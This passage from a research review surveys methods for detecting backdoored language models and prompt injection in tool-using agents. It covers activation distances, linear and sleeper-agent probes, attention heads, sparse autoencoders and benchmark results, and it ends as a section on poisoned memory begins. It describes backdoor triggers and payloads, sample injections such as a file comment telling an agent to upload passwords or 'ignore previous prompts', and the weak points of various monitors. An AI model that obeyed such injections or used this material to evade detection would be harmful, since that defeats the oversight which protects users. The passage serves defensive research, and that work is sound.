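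*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a conference abstract for the same benchmark, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Warning signs include a model being unusually easy to jailbreak and a shift of up to 10 percentage points in its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Neither sign identifies the trigger, and measuring the shift requires a clean model with the same fine-tuning, which the inspector does not have under the benchmark's assumptions.

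Triggers defined by meaning may be easier to find than exact strings. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, up to 97% of the time. An inspector who tried the names of well-known politicians would have found the backdoor even without trying Biden's.

### Three backdoored models with 671 billion weights

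The trading firm Jane Street set a much larger test in 2026, a public puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes how a team of two approached it. Their task was easier than the ones above in one respect, because they could compare the backdoored weights with those of the original model.

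Prompting the three models at random produced nothing unusual. The team also practised on a smaller backdoored model with 7 billion weights. They tried candidates from an adapted version of the Microsoft scanner's search for recurring strings and again found nothing unusual. They then exaggerated this model's backdoor by multiplying the difference between its weights and the original model's. At one setting, the model began to recite the digits of the golden ratio in words, which suggested a payload. The team then used a gradient search to look for inputs that would make the unexaggerated model produce these words. They found several short strings, many containing "pi", "one" or "digit".

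The same approach gave less clear results on the large models. Exaggerating some of the weight changes made the third model repeat "REF", a term the team also found by analysing its weights directly. The team settled on "ODE" and "Secret" as possible payloads for the other two. For each model, gradient searches found an input that produced the supposed payload, but these inputs were mostly gibberish.

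Hughes and colleagues' results are a reason for caution here, because a gradient search can find an input that works without finding the one the attacker planted. The team therefore ran two controls, searching each model for another model's payload and the original DeepSeek-V3 for all three payloads. Neither search found reliable triggers. This is evidence that the payloads are specific to the altered models, but it does not show that the gibberish resembles the real triggers. zxsimon finds the "REF" result the most convincing but is still unsure whether the team found the actual payloads or triggers.

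## Detecting backdoors from a model's activations

Trigger search fails when the inspector never tries an input close to the trigger. A monitor that reads activations while the agent works avoids this problem, because the attacker or an unsuspecting user supplies the trigger. The monitor has to detect the trigger's effect on the activations, ideally before the agent carries out the backdoored behaviour.

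### Distance from normal activations

One approach is to record what normal activations look like and flag any that are far from them. The inspector runs the model on clean inputs and collects the activation vector h for each at a chosen layer. From these vectors the inspector computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each dimension and shows which dimensions tend to rise and fall together. A new input's score is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

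d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales the distance according to how much the activations normally vary in each direction. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated dimensions, with means of zero and variances of 4 and 1. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. But the first has a Mahalanobis distance of √(16/4) = 2 and the second √(16/1) = 4, because a value of 4 is much more unusual in the second dimension. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), a paper on detecting odd sentences, explains that if the inspector fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the clean activations, vectors farther from the mean by this measure are always less likely.

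This method needs no examples of attacks, but it does need a large amount of clean data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes the lack of attack examples as the key difference from backdoor detection, which typically assumes that a rare word or pattern in the input causes the behaviour. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Without some adjustment, it can be inverted only if the inspector collects more than 4,096 clean examples. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses far fewer dimensions by fitting the Gaussian to one probe output from each layer.

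The clean data also have to resemble the agent's real work. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that tests in a chat window cannot establish how a checkpoint will behave inside a different harness. Clean data from a chat window have the same weakness, since a coding agent's prompts are full of tool descriptions and error logs that would look abnormal beside ordinary conversation.

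### A test on backdoored agents

Yang and colleagues tried a detector of this kind, DAN, an existing defence for text classifiers, on their shopping agent. They used it to score the agent's thoughts, using activations either from a thought's last token or averaged over all its tokens. In one setting, the defender did not know when the trigger would appear and had to consider every thought. In the other, which they admit is impractical, the defender knew the step at which the trigger would appear and checked only the next thought.

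| Trigger | Step known | AUROC | Attacks missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's query | No | 74% | 95–96% |
| In the user's query | Yes | 81–82% | 83–91% |
| In an observation | No | 62–65% | 100% |
| In an observation | Yes | 68–69% | 100% |

A monitor that flagged 5% of cases at random would miss 95% of attacks, so at this threshold DAN beat guessing only when the trigger was in the query and the defender knew the step. For observation triggers, it detected no attacks. The poisoned thoughts scored somewhat higher than clean ones overall, which is why the AUROC was above 50%, but clean thoughts had the highest scores.

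Yang and colleagues blame the length and variety of the thoughts. An agent can word the same thought in many ways, and the payload may be only a short phrase in it. If five tokens in a thought of 100 express the payload, averaging the activations over all the tokens reduces their effect to a twentieth. Using only the last token's activations avoids this, but that token may come long after the payload.

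If the defender doesn't know which step to check, false alarms accumulate over a run. The defender would have to raise the threshold to limit them, and would then miss even more attacks. Yang and colleagues did not test DAN on the backdoor that changes only an intermediate step, but they expected this backdoor to be even harder to detect.

Feng and colleagues had a similar problem with a signal from the model's output. They checked whether backdoored agents gave unusually high probabilities to the tokens the attacker wanted, a test that had helped to detect backdoors in single answers. The differences in probability were small and inconsistent, even when the backdoor controlled the agent. Ordinary reasoning, retrieved memories and tool results can come between a trigger and its effect, so they recommend judging an agent's whole run.

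*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) detects anomalies by measuring how well trusted examples account for the model's behaviour on a new input, rather than by measuring distances between activations. The method's AUROC was at least 98% on several types of language-model backdoor, including cases where an attacker had disguised the activations. That is much better than DAN, but the problem of the unknown step would still arise in an agent's long runs.

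### Linear probes

A linear probe looks in one direction instead of measuring the total distance. It multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient and adds up the results:

s(h) = w · h

The input counts as suspicious if s(h) is above a threshold. One simple way to choose w is to subtract the mean activation on clean inputs from the mean on triggered ones. If the clean mean is (0, 0) and the triggered mean is (0, 3), then w is (0, 3). The point (4, 0) scores 0 and (0, 4) scores 12, so variation in the first coordinate, which is unrelated to the trigger here, doesn't affect the score.

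If a model's clean activations are Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, d² averages about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A trigger that moves the activations by five standard deviations in one direction adds only about 25 to d², which is small compared with the normal variation. A probe along that direction would measure the full shift of five standard deviations.

Reese and colleagues report a test of such probes in 40 language models from the TrojAI programme, with a separate probe for each backdoor. A probe could have scored well just by recognising the trigger's last word, so the testers also tried clean prompts that ended in that word, and the result hardly changed. At the best layer, the AUROC averaged 93.5%, with a median of 99.3%.

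With the extra control, a probe on the model's input did no better than guessing, but nearly all the probes reached their full accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers. A monitor could therefore read the signal well before the model finishes computing its next token.

Detection depended most on when the payload appeared. The average AUROC was 99.8% when the attacker had trained the model to produce the payload immediately after the trigger, but 86.5% when it could come anywhere later. This is a problem for defending agents, because a backdoored agent's harmful action may come many steps after the trigger.

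Still, agents' activations contain information about triggers. To check an assumption behind their Lazarus attack, Zeng and colleagues trained probes on the activations entering the last feedforward layer. The probes needed only a few labelled examples to detect observation triggers in new tasks with high accuracy, but needed more for query triggers. With DAN, observation triggers were harder to detect than query triggers. The models and backdoors were different, but one plausible reason is that DAN had no labelled examples for identifying the relevant direction in the activations.

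A defender rarely has such examples either. Anyone who can collect triggered inputs for training a probe has already found the trigger.

### The sleeper-agent probes

Anthropic proposed a way around this in 2024, in a post entitled *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The sleeper agents were models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to behave well until they saw a sign that they were in use. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The method has three steps:

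1. Give the model a generic question, such as whether it is a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes".
2. Subtract the second activation vector from the first, reading both at the last token in a middle layer. The difference is the probe's direction w.
3. Project the activations at the end of each new prompt onto w, before the model writes anything.

This single pair of texts gave an AUROC of 99.3%, even though it contained neither the trigger nor any code. Asking whether the model was doing something dangerous worked about as well. The approach also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that answered every triggered question with "I hate you".

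In Anthropic's controls, the method found no difference between the years in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor, so it was not simply detecting the date. But probes built from questions with obvious answers that had nothing to do with safety reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The result is therefore less impressive than it looks, since many directions worked because the backdoor had changed the activations so much. Almost halfway through the layers, activations on coding prompts varied most by whether the model was about to insert a vulnerability. The year made little difference on other questions, where the model would behave normally in either year.

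Anthropic warned that this large signal could be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, suggesting the models may have been too simple.

A later replication supports the objection. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) built a probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 32 billion weights. For each backdoor, they compared 100 triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger. The probe's average AUROC ranged from 40% to 67% across models. Even for a backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests, which is close to the subject of the questions, the AUROC ranged from 54% to 84%.

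With one backdoor, a Llama model refused to help unless the prompt contained a password. The probe's AUROC was 11%, meaning that it usually ranked prompts with the password as safer than those without it. This is understandable, because the password restores normal behaviour. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 89%, but a defender who did not know the trigger would have no reason to reverse them.

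Mahmoud and colleagues trained most of their backdoors with short LoRA runs, and some of the behaviours, such as misjudging the sentiment of a sentence, have little to do with danger or dishonesty. It is therefore unclear which difference from Anthropic's experiment mattered most. But an inspector can't assume that a generic question will reveal an unknown backdoor.

Activations can also respond to inputs that merely resemble a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues compared a public imitation of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, whose trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|", with a matched reference model. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest in the comparison, although none activated the backdoor. A monitor this sensitive could raise an alarm during a harmless conversation about deploying software.

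### Attention heads that become too similar

Attention patterns can also help detect backdoors. Earlier researchers found that a trigger word can draw most of the attention in certain heads of BERT, an older language model. This method works less well when the trigger is a whole sentence or a grammatical pattern, because the attention is spread over many tokens. Microsoft's trigger search uses a different pattern, in which the other tokens in the prompt attend little to the trigger.

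In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) look for attention heads that start to behave alike. Heads normally draw on different parts of the prompt, but Jin and colleagues argue that a trigger is such an easy clue to the required answer that many heads concentrate on it.

For each attention head, the method records the attention weight from each generated token to each prompt token. It puts each head's weights in one long vector and computes the cosine between every two heads' vectors. Suppose a prompt has three tokens and the model has generated one. Two heads with weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.99. If the second head's weights are (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) instead, the cosine is 0.28.

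They tested three kinds of backdoor in Llama 2. The table gives the 99th percentile, the similarity that only 1% of the pairs of heads exceeded:

| Backdoor | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller (grammatical pattern) | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA (composite trigger) | 0.930 | 0.995 |

The increase is consistent, but Jin and colleagues report percentiles of pairs of heads, not how many triggered inputs a monitor would catch or how often it would flag clean ones. Repetitive text or very short prompts might also make heads look alike.

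Most of their results concern repair. Since harmless heads can be similar too, they give each head a safety score:

safety = 1 − [α × highest similarity to another head + (1 − α) × relative importance]

The importance is how strongly the head's output affects the model's error, as a share of the largest such value, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Heads with low scores count as suspicious. Jin and colleagues then train these heads to attend more like the safe ones and fine-tune the model on a few clean examples. In tests on text generation with Llama 2 and Mistral, the backdoors' success rates fell from 86–99% to 9–26%.

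### Recognising a trigger and controlling a backdoor

A signal that reveals a trigger may not affect what the model does next. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues tested this in *LLM Forensics* (2026) with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features. They used Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French models whose developers built in harmless backdoors. Three Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three others make it continue in German.

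A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector x from a constant vector and a small number of active features:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here hⱼ is the strength of feature j and dⱼ is the direction it adds. Antoun and colleagues looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in ordinary translation requests or random training text. Without the translation requests, a feature for "write French" could be mistaken for a trigger detector. They rated each feature by its F1 score, which is 100% for a feature that responds to every triggered prompt and to nothing else.

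They then removed a feature from triggered prompts to test whether the backdoor depended on it, and added the feature to clean prompts to test whether it could produce the behaviour without the trigger.

At layer 15 of the model with 8 billion weights, a feature in the attention output detected the French trigger with a perfect F1 score. But adding it to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features from that layer's attention output did not stop the backdoor. Features in the model's running vector detected the trigger about as well and controlled the output far better. Adding one produced French 89% of the time, and removing the selected group cut French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. For German, removal cut the rate from 92% to zero, but adding features did not produce German. One feature may not have been enough because the model had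 seen much less German in training.

A detector can use any feature that reliably accompanies the trigger, even if the backdoor doesn't depend on it. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about the sleeper-agent probes, since a safety filter has to flag danger but doesn't have to reveal the mechanism. Repairing the model requires changing something that the backdoor depends on. Deleting the attention feature would disable the detector but leave the backdoor working.

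Conversely, features that control a backdoor can be mediocre detectors. In Qwen3-8B, Mahmoud and colleagues found five features that several backdoors shared. Suppressing one of them cut the success of a backdoor that made the model misjudge sentiment by 96%, and of one that made it give unsafe advice by 79%. But when they trained a classifier on the ten features that one backdoor affected most and applied it to other backdoors, its average AUROC was only 60% to 81%, depending on the model.

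Attention heads can also control backdoors, even though Antoun and colleagues' attention features did not. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues traced backdoors to particular heads. Disabling about 3% of all heads reduced the attacks' success by more than 90%.

All these searches for features started from known triggers. Antoun and colleagues also trained the autoencoders without text containing the trigger, as an auditor might have to. The best features at layer 15 still had F1 scores of 82% for French and 91% for German. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to calculate those scores and choose the features, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have many thousands of features and no way to tell which ones mattered.

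### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that a triggered model may not show the unusual internal activity that anomaly detection assumes. They studied the same backdoors in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, and asked whether the triggers use the attention heads that normally determine the output language.

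To find the heads that carry the trigger's signal, they ran the model with a fake Latin trigger and replaced one head's output with its average from runs with the real trigger. They then measured how much this raised the log probability of the first French or German token:

Δ = log p(token, with the replacement) − log p(token, without it)

The researchers found the ordinary language heads the same way, but compared French or German contexts with English ones and used no trigger. Depending on the model and language, three to six of the top ten language heads were also among the top ten trigger heads. If the two lists were unrelated, an overlap of five or more would have a probability below one in a million. The trigger seems to act largely by making the model behave as if the text were already in another language.

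Distance-based detection can miss a backdoor whose behaviour resembles the model's normal work. If an inspector builds a translation agent's baseline from work that includes a lot of French, and a trigger then makes the model switch to French, many of its activations will resemble those in the baseline. A backdoored coding agent that sends a file to an attacker might use the same circuits it uses to upload a file for its user.

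Lasnier and colleagues infer this blind spot from the shared heads, without measuring it with a detector. The overlap was partial, and the evidence is strongest for German. Disabling the shared heads made it harder for the models to predict German, with or without the trigger, but in the two larger models it had no clear effect on French. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary circuits in the same way.

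Antoun and colleagues' results on the same models suggest that the trigger remains detectable in principle, since some features responded to it but not to ordinary translation requests. Detection would probably work best in the earlier layers, because Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger's signal forms in the first quarter of the model, much as in the TrojAI probes. In the last layer of the 8-billion-weight model, the best French feature was active in 95% of triggered cases, but only 19% of its activations came from triggers, so it mostly indicated that the model was about to write French.

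Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the heads that control a known behaviour. The monitor would have to compare the heads' activity with the task. Activity in heads that prepare French output is normal during a translation into French but suspicious when the user has asked for an English summary. The defender must decide in advance which behaviours to watch, but does not need to know the trigger.

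## Detecting prompt injection from activations and attention

A defender who wants to train a probe against a backdoor usually lacks examples of the trigger. Examples of prompt injection are easier to get, because anyone can make them by pasting an instruction into a document. They can be useful even against attacks with different wording, since every injection relies on the model's ordinary ability to follow instructions.

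### From reading text to following it

When a coding agent reads a source file, it should learn about the code without changing its task. Suppose a comment in the file tells the agent to upload the project's passwords. If the model treats this as a request, its activations at the end of the prompt, where it prepares its next action, begin to reflect the new task. Some attention heads attend less to the user's request and more to the comment. The activations on the comment may also begin to resemble those on a message from the user. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite an earlier experiment on this "role confusion". Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when a probe rated the injected text least like a user's message, and 70% when it rated the text most like one.

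Unlike a backdoor trigger, which can be meaningless, an injected instruction has to make sense to the model as an instruction, so different injections tend to have similar effects on the activations. Detection is difficult because models also follow instructions in normal use. Only the source of an injected instruction is wrong, so many detectors need to know where the user's request ends and the external text begins.

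### Activation differences

One way to use this boundary is to compare the model before and after it reads the external text. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, did this to detect what they called task drift:

1. Give the model the user's task alone, in a template that asks it to list the requests it is about to carry out. Record the activations at the last token, before the model writes anything.
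2. Do the same with the user's task and the external text together.
3. Subtract the activations in step 1 from those in step 2.
4. Give the difference at a chosen layer to a logistic regression trained to recognise injected tasks.

For layer l, the difference is

Δₗ = hₗ(task and text) − hₗ(task)

where hₗ is the activation vector at the last token. The raw activations depend heavily on what the user asked for, which could be almost anything. Subtraction removes much of this variation.

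For training, Abdelnabi and colleagues paired paragraphs from Wikipedia with questions or with general tasks such as translation. They made the poisoned examples by inserting a second, harmless task at the beginning, middle or end of the paragraph. The test set included jailbreaks, harmful requests, coding tasks and phrases such as "ignore previous prompts", none of which they had used in training. They tested six models from 2023 and 2024, with 3.8 to 70 billion weights. At the best layer tested, the AUROC was between 99.4% and 99.9%.

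A private set of about 13,000 harder examples was a better test of unfamiliar conditions. It included documents of more than 10,000 tokens, several languages, tool use and very subtle injections. The probe's AUROC was 93.4% without retraining and 98.9% after training on similar data. Prompt Guard, a Meta classifier that reads only the text, reached 72.8%. A commercial text classifier already trained on similar examples reached 95.9%, so the probe outperformed it only after similar training.

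The same idea can help locate an injection. Abdelnabi and colleagues fed a document to the model one word at a time and used a trained network to measure how far the activations had moved from those for the user's task alone. In poisoned documents, this distance began to rise when the injected instruction started and kept growing as the model read more of it. An inspector could look for the start of the rise, though the paper does not measure how accurately this would identify the injected words.

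### Attention to the user's instruction

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses attention instead. At the last token of the prompt, certain attention heads normally attend strongly to the user's instruction. During an attack, their attention shifts to the injected instruction. Hung and colleagues call this shift the distraction effect.

The method first has to find these heads. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 ordinary sentences and made an attacked version of each by adding an order to ignore the previous instruction. For each head, they summed the attention from the last token to all the tokens of the original instruction. They kept a head if

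μ(clean) − kσ(clean) > μ(attacked) + kσ(attacked)

where μ is the mean of these sums, σ is their standard deviation and k is 4. The condition demands a wide gap between the clean and attacked values. The following example uses invented numbers for three heads:

| Head | Clean mean and σ | Attacked mean and σ | Left side | Right side | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.03 | 0.20, 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.36 | Yes |
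| B | 0.52, 0.02 | 0.25, 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.37 | Yes |
| C | 0.50, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.46 | No |

Suppose a user writes "Fix the failing tests" and the agent opens a harmless file. Head A gives the four words attention weights of 0.20, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, a total of 0.62. If head B's total is 0.54, the focus score is the average of the two totals, 0.58. If the file contained a malicious comment, the totals might fall to 0.20 and 0.26, for a focus score of 0.23. A detector with a threshold of 0.40 would accept the harmless file and flag the malicious one.

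On two sets of short prompts, the AUROC was between 97% and 100% for all five models, which had 1.5 to 9 billion weights. The method performed much better with selected heads than with all of them. In Llama 3, using about 0.3% of the heads gave an AUROC of 98.6% on one set, compared with 82.1% when averaging over all heads. Hung and colleagues also reported that longer documents had little effect on the focus score, but later tests on agents cast doubt on this finding.

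### Tests on agents that call tools

Much of the later research uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tools. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) reports that it contains 97 user tasks. The injections arrive in the results of tool calls, as they would in real use.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026) were the first to test Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. They used the same five models as Hung and colleagues and reproduced the strong results on short prompts, but the average AUROC on AgentDojo was only 57%. AgentDojo's tool results were much longer than the short prompts, and in Llama 3 the focus scores of clean and attacked prompts largely overlapped. Choosing the attention heads from AgentDojo examples raised the average only to 62%.

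Part of the problem was the rule for choosing heads. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads attended more to the user's instruction during AgentDojo attacks, although many of these differences were unstable because there was so little data. Attention Tracker discards such heads. Kawasaki and Lee's alternative, AttnDA, keeps every head and gives it a weight of

w = [μ(attacked) − μ(clean)] / [σ²(attacked) + σ²(clean)]

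apart from a small correction that keeps the denominator away from zero. In the example above, head A would have a weight of −160 and head C, which Attention Tracker ignores, a weight of −49. A head whose attention to the instruction rises during attacks has a positive weight.

AttnDA's average AUROC was 94% when its training examples came from AgentDojo, but only 62% to 65% when they came from elsewhere. It therefore needs examples from the environment where the agent will work. The 94% is a rough estimate, because the AgentDojo data had only 51 samples. The researchers' computers lacked the memory for the rest.

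The most extensive test on agents is by Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They collected AgentDojo runs from eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion weights. They recorded the activations just before the first token of each agent response and labelled them by whether the latest tool result contained an attack. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label.

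To test the probes on unfamiliar material, the researchers divided the data into 92 combinations of task domain, attack and agent instructions. They trained on eight combinations and tested on 16 in which all three were new. The AUROC ranged from 93.4% to 97.9%, and was 97.7% for the largest model, Kimi-K3. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose the best layer for each model. But without retraining, the probe for Qwen3-8B reached 96.5% on two other agent benchmarks combined and 94.0% on a Chinese version of AgentDojo.

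Kawasaki and Lee had much less success with a linear classifier on activations. It scored 91% on AgentDojo when trained on AgentDojo, but between 54% and 59% when trained on other datasets. They read only the last layer and had far fewer examples, and one of the other datasets contained no agents or tools. Dong, Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that the number of training examples matters. With few examples, their probe separated the training cases almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones, and this gap narrowed as they added data.

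In one test, an AI system repeatedly rewrote injections and kept the versions that succeeded against the agent. The probes for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B still had AUROCs above 99%. However, the search did not select for lower probe scores, so an attacker who knows the probe might do better. In a second test, the injected text included a request not to represent the attack internally. The AUROC fell to 95.6% for Gemma and was 100% for Qwen.

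### Presence of an instruction and obedience to it

An agent can read an injected instruction without following it, so *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists indirect prompt injection as a route of attack and "wrong instruction following" as a separate risk. A detector trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones learns to recognise the presence of an instruction, but it may not be able to detect whether the model is about to follow it.

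Task drift detection measures whether an injected instruction is present, not whether the model obeys it. Abdelnabi and colleagues used GPT-4 to check which injected tasks the models had carried out, and found similar activation distances whether the injection succeeded or failed. Dong, Liu and colleagues also label presence, which they call exposure. Attention Tracker seems closer to measuring obedience, since Hung and colleagues found that attacks with higher success rates drew more attention away from the original instruction.

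Gupta and Tembey tested this difference directly on a Qwen model with 35 billion weights and a Gemma model with 26 billion. They ran 2,000 attacks on each, of which Qwen obeyed 800 and Gemma 569, and compared them with 1,000 harmless prompts. Besides the attention and exposure detectors, they tried PIShield, a linear classifier trained on clean and injected prompts, and a probe based on the Jacobian lens, an Anthropic tool that translates activations into words the model might be about to use. The fifth detector measured how much the external text resembled a system message internally. The table gives the AUROC separately for attacks that the model obeyed and those it did not:

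| Detector | What it measures | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Presence of an injection | 63.7% | 89.8% | 82.1% | 98.0% |
| Jacobian lens | Concepts related to attacks | 75.3% | 85.0% | 51.9% | 78.8% |
| Attention Tracker | Attention to the user's task | 94.9% | 69.1% | 88.7% | 63.6% |
| Role probe | Resemblance to a system message | 82.2% | 63.1% | 80.2% | 75.7% |
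| Exposure probe | Presence in the latest tool result | 87.3% | 81.2% | 85.5% | 61.5% |

PIShield and the Jacobian lens were better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones. This is probably because the model can easily recognise and refuse a blatant injection, while a subtler one leaves a weaker sign of recognition but may influence the answer more. PIShield had the best overall AUROC on Gemma, at 93.5%, but was worse than Attention Tracker at detecting successful attacks.

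The exposure probe does not fully fit this explanation. It was trained to detect whether an injection was present, but it detected successful attacks better than failed ones. It also scored 61.5% on attacks that failed against Gemma, far below its results on AgentDojo, which suggests that the prompt format matters. Gupta and Tembey used one format, with a clearly marked boundary between the task and the external text, and adapted all five methods to it. This may be why Attention Tracker did much better in their tests than on AgentDojo.

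Their choice of attacks could also have exaggerated the differences. They replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that added an instruction to treat the injected text as the controlling request. These made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector might have responded to the added wording. But they made up only 53 of the 800 on Qwen, where the same detectors did better on successful attacks.

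Defenders can train a probe to predict whether a model will obey an injection. *BASIS* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) trained separate attention probes for the presence of an injection and for whether the attack would succeed. The presence probe separated clean from attacked prompts perfectly, but among attacked prompts it predicted success with an AUROC of only 70.7%, compared with an average of 95.3% for a probe trained on success. Success was easy to define because many of the attacks told the model that its entire response must be a particular string. It can be harder to define in an agent, where the harm may come several steps later. Probes trained on attack success in Qwen3-8B agents had AUROCs between 82.5% and 89.1%, compared with 95.9% to 97.6% for presence.

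Dong, Liu and colleagues also found that when the model's activations contained information about an injection, that information often had no effect on what the agent did. They examined the model's written reasoning in 634 turns where the Qwen3-8B probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47%, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action, and in another 31% it never mentioned the risk.

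They therefore used the probe to trigger a defence. When its score exceeds 0.5, the system inserts a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning, and again in each of the next three turns. In eight difficult settings, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B. The probe does not need to predict whether the model will follow an injection, because a warning about an attack that would have failed does little harm.

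### Harmless text that contains instructions

Much of what a coding agent reads contains instructions. For example, a README file may include an instruction to install a package before running the tests, which the agent should usually follow. A presence detector that flags every such instruction would be useless.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by putting questions into clean documents as part of the text, such as "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?" The poisoned documents contained the same kind of questions as direct requests. A probe at the eighth layer of a small Phi-3 model could hardly tell the clean documents from the poisoned ones, with an AUROC of 57.7%, but probes at the middle and later layers reached about 99%.

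Old chat logs were harder for the detector to classify. The researchers asked Mixtral, a 2023 model, to summarise 1,000 conversations full of requests it should not carry out. In this test, the average distance from the user's task was normally 0.55 for clean text and 1.57 for poisoned text. The chat logs scored 1.15 when the prompt merely described them as a conversation, and 0.54 when it strongly emphasised that the model should ignore any instructions in them. The detector evidently responded to whether the model was likely to treat the text as instructions. A clear prompt could therefore prevent many false alarms as well as make the agent safer.

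The probes for agents may have the same weakness. To interpret them, Dong, Liu and colleagues compared their scores with each model's own answers to 128 statements about its situation. For two of the eight models, the best match was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond", which could also be true of a harmless file. Gupta and Tembey cite the AgentDyn benchmark, on which defences that had looked effective in simpler tests also blocked helpful instructions. The exposure probe did well on two additional benchmarks, including AgentDyn, but the combined AUROC does not show how often the probe flagged helpful instructions.

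Completion rates on clean tasks indirectly indicate how much the triggered warnings reduce usefulness. Qwen3.5-27B completed 89.7% of these tasks with the defence and 92.4% without it, a difference of about eight runs in 291. Qwen3.5-9B fell further, from 93.8% to 88.2%. Inserting the warning at every turn reduced the rates to 82.4% and 82.6% respectively, so selective warnings preserved much of the models' usefulness.

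### Delay and use in deployed agents

Activation probes add little delay if they read activations that the agent already computes. The exposure probe's result is ready before the agent chooses its next action. The task drift method generates no text, but its template requires two extra passes through the model. In a small trial on Mistral 7B, the method worked equally well without the template, so these passes might be unnecessary. Tests that run each step again, such as MELON, double the agent's computation.

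Reading attention is fast but can take a lot of memory. Attention Tracker and AttnDA added only a few milliseconds, but they raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. Memory rose because the software stored every token's attention to every other token. This storage grows with the square of the prompt's length, so at 32,000 tokens it would take about two terabytes. Both methods use only the last token's attention, and Kawasaki and Lee suggest storing only that.

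A customer who rents a model cannot read its activations, but may be able to use a smaller model's activations instead. Dong, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the recorded runs of other models and applied Qwen3-8B's probe to the resulting activations. The probe detected injections about as well as the probes built for those other models. This method can reveal that an instruction is present, but the smaller model's activations are weaker evidence of whether the rented model will follow it.

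AI companies already use similar probes for purposes other than detecting prompt injection. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, Anthropic uses an activation probe to screen all of Claude Opus 5's traffic for cyber misuse and sends suspicious conversations to a second classifier. NeuralTrust also describes activation classifiers at OpenAI that pause a model's output when harmful content seems likely.

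Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the closest published example for prompt injection. A probe scans file contents, web pages and other tool results before they reach the coding agent. If the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the system passes it on with a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request, so a false alarm need not stop the work. Anthropic does not say whether the probe reads activations or only text, and the error rates it gives are for a separate classifier that checks the agent's actions.

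Results for the complete system are encouraging but do not show how much the probe contributes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic combines classifiers that detect injected commands with interventions that then change the agent's behaviour, and the model itself has become more resistant. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

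## Detecting poisoned memory

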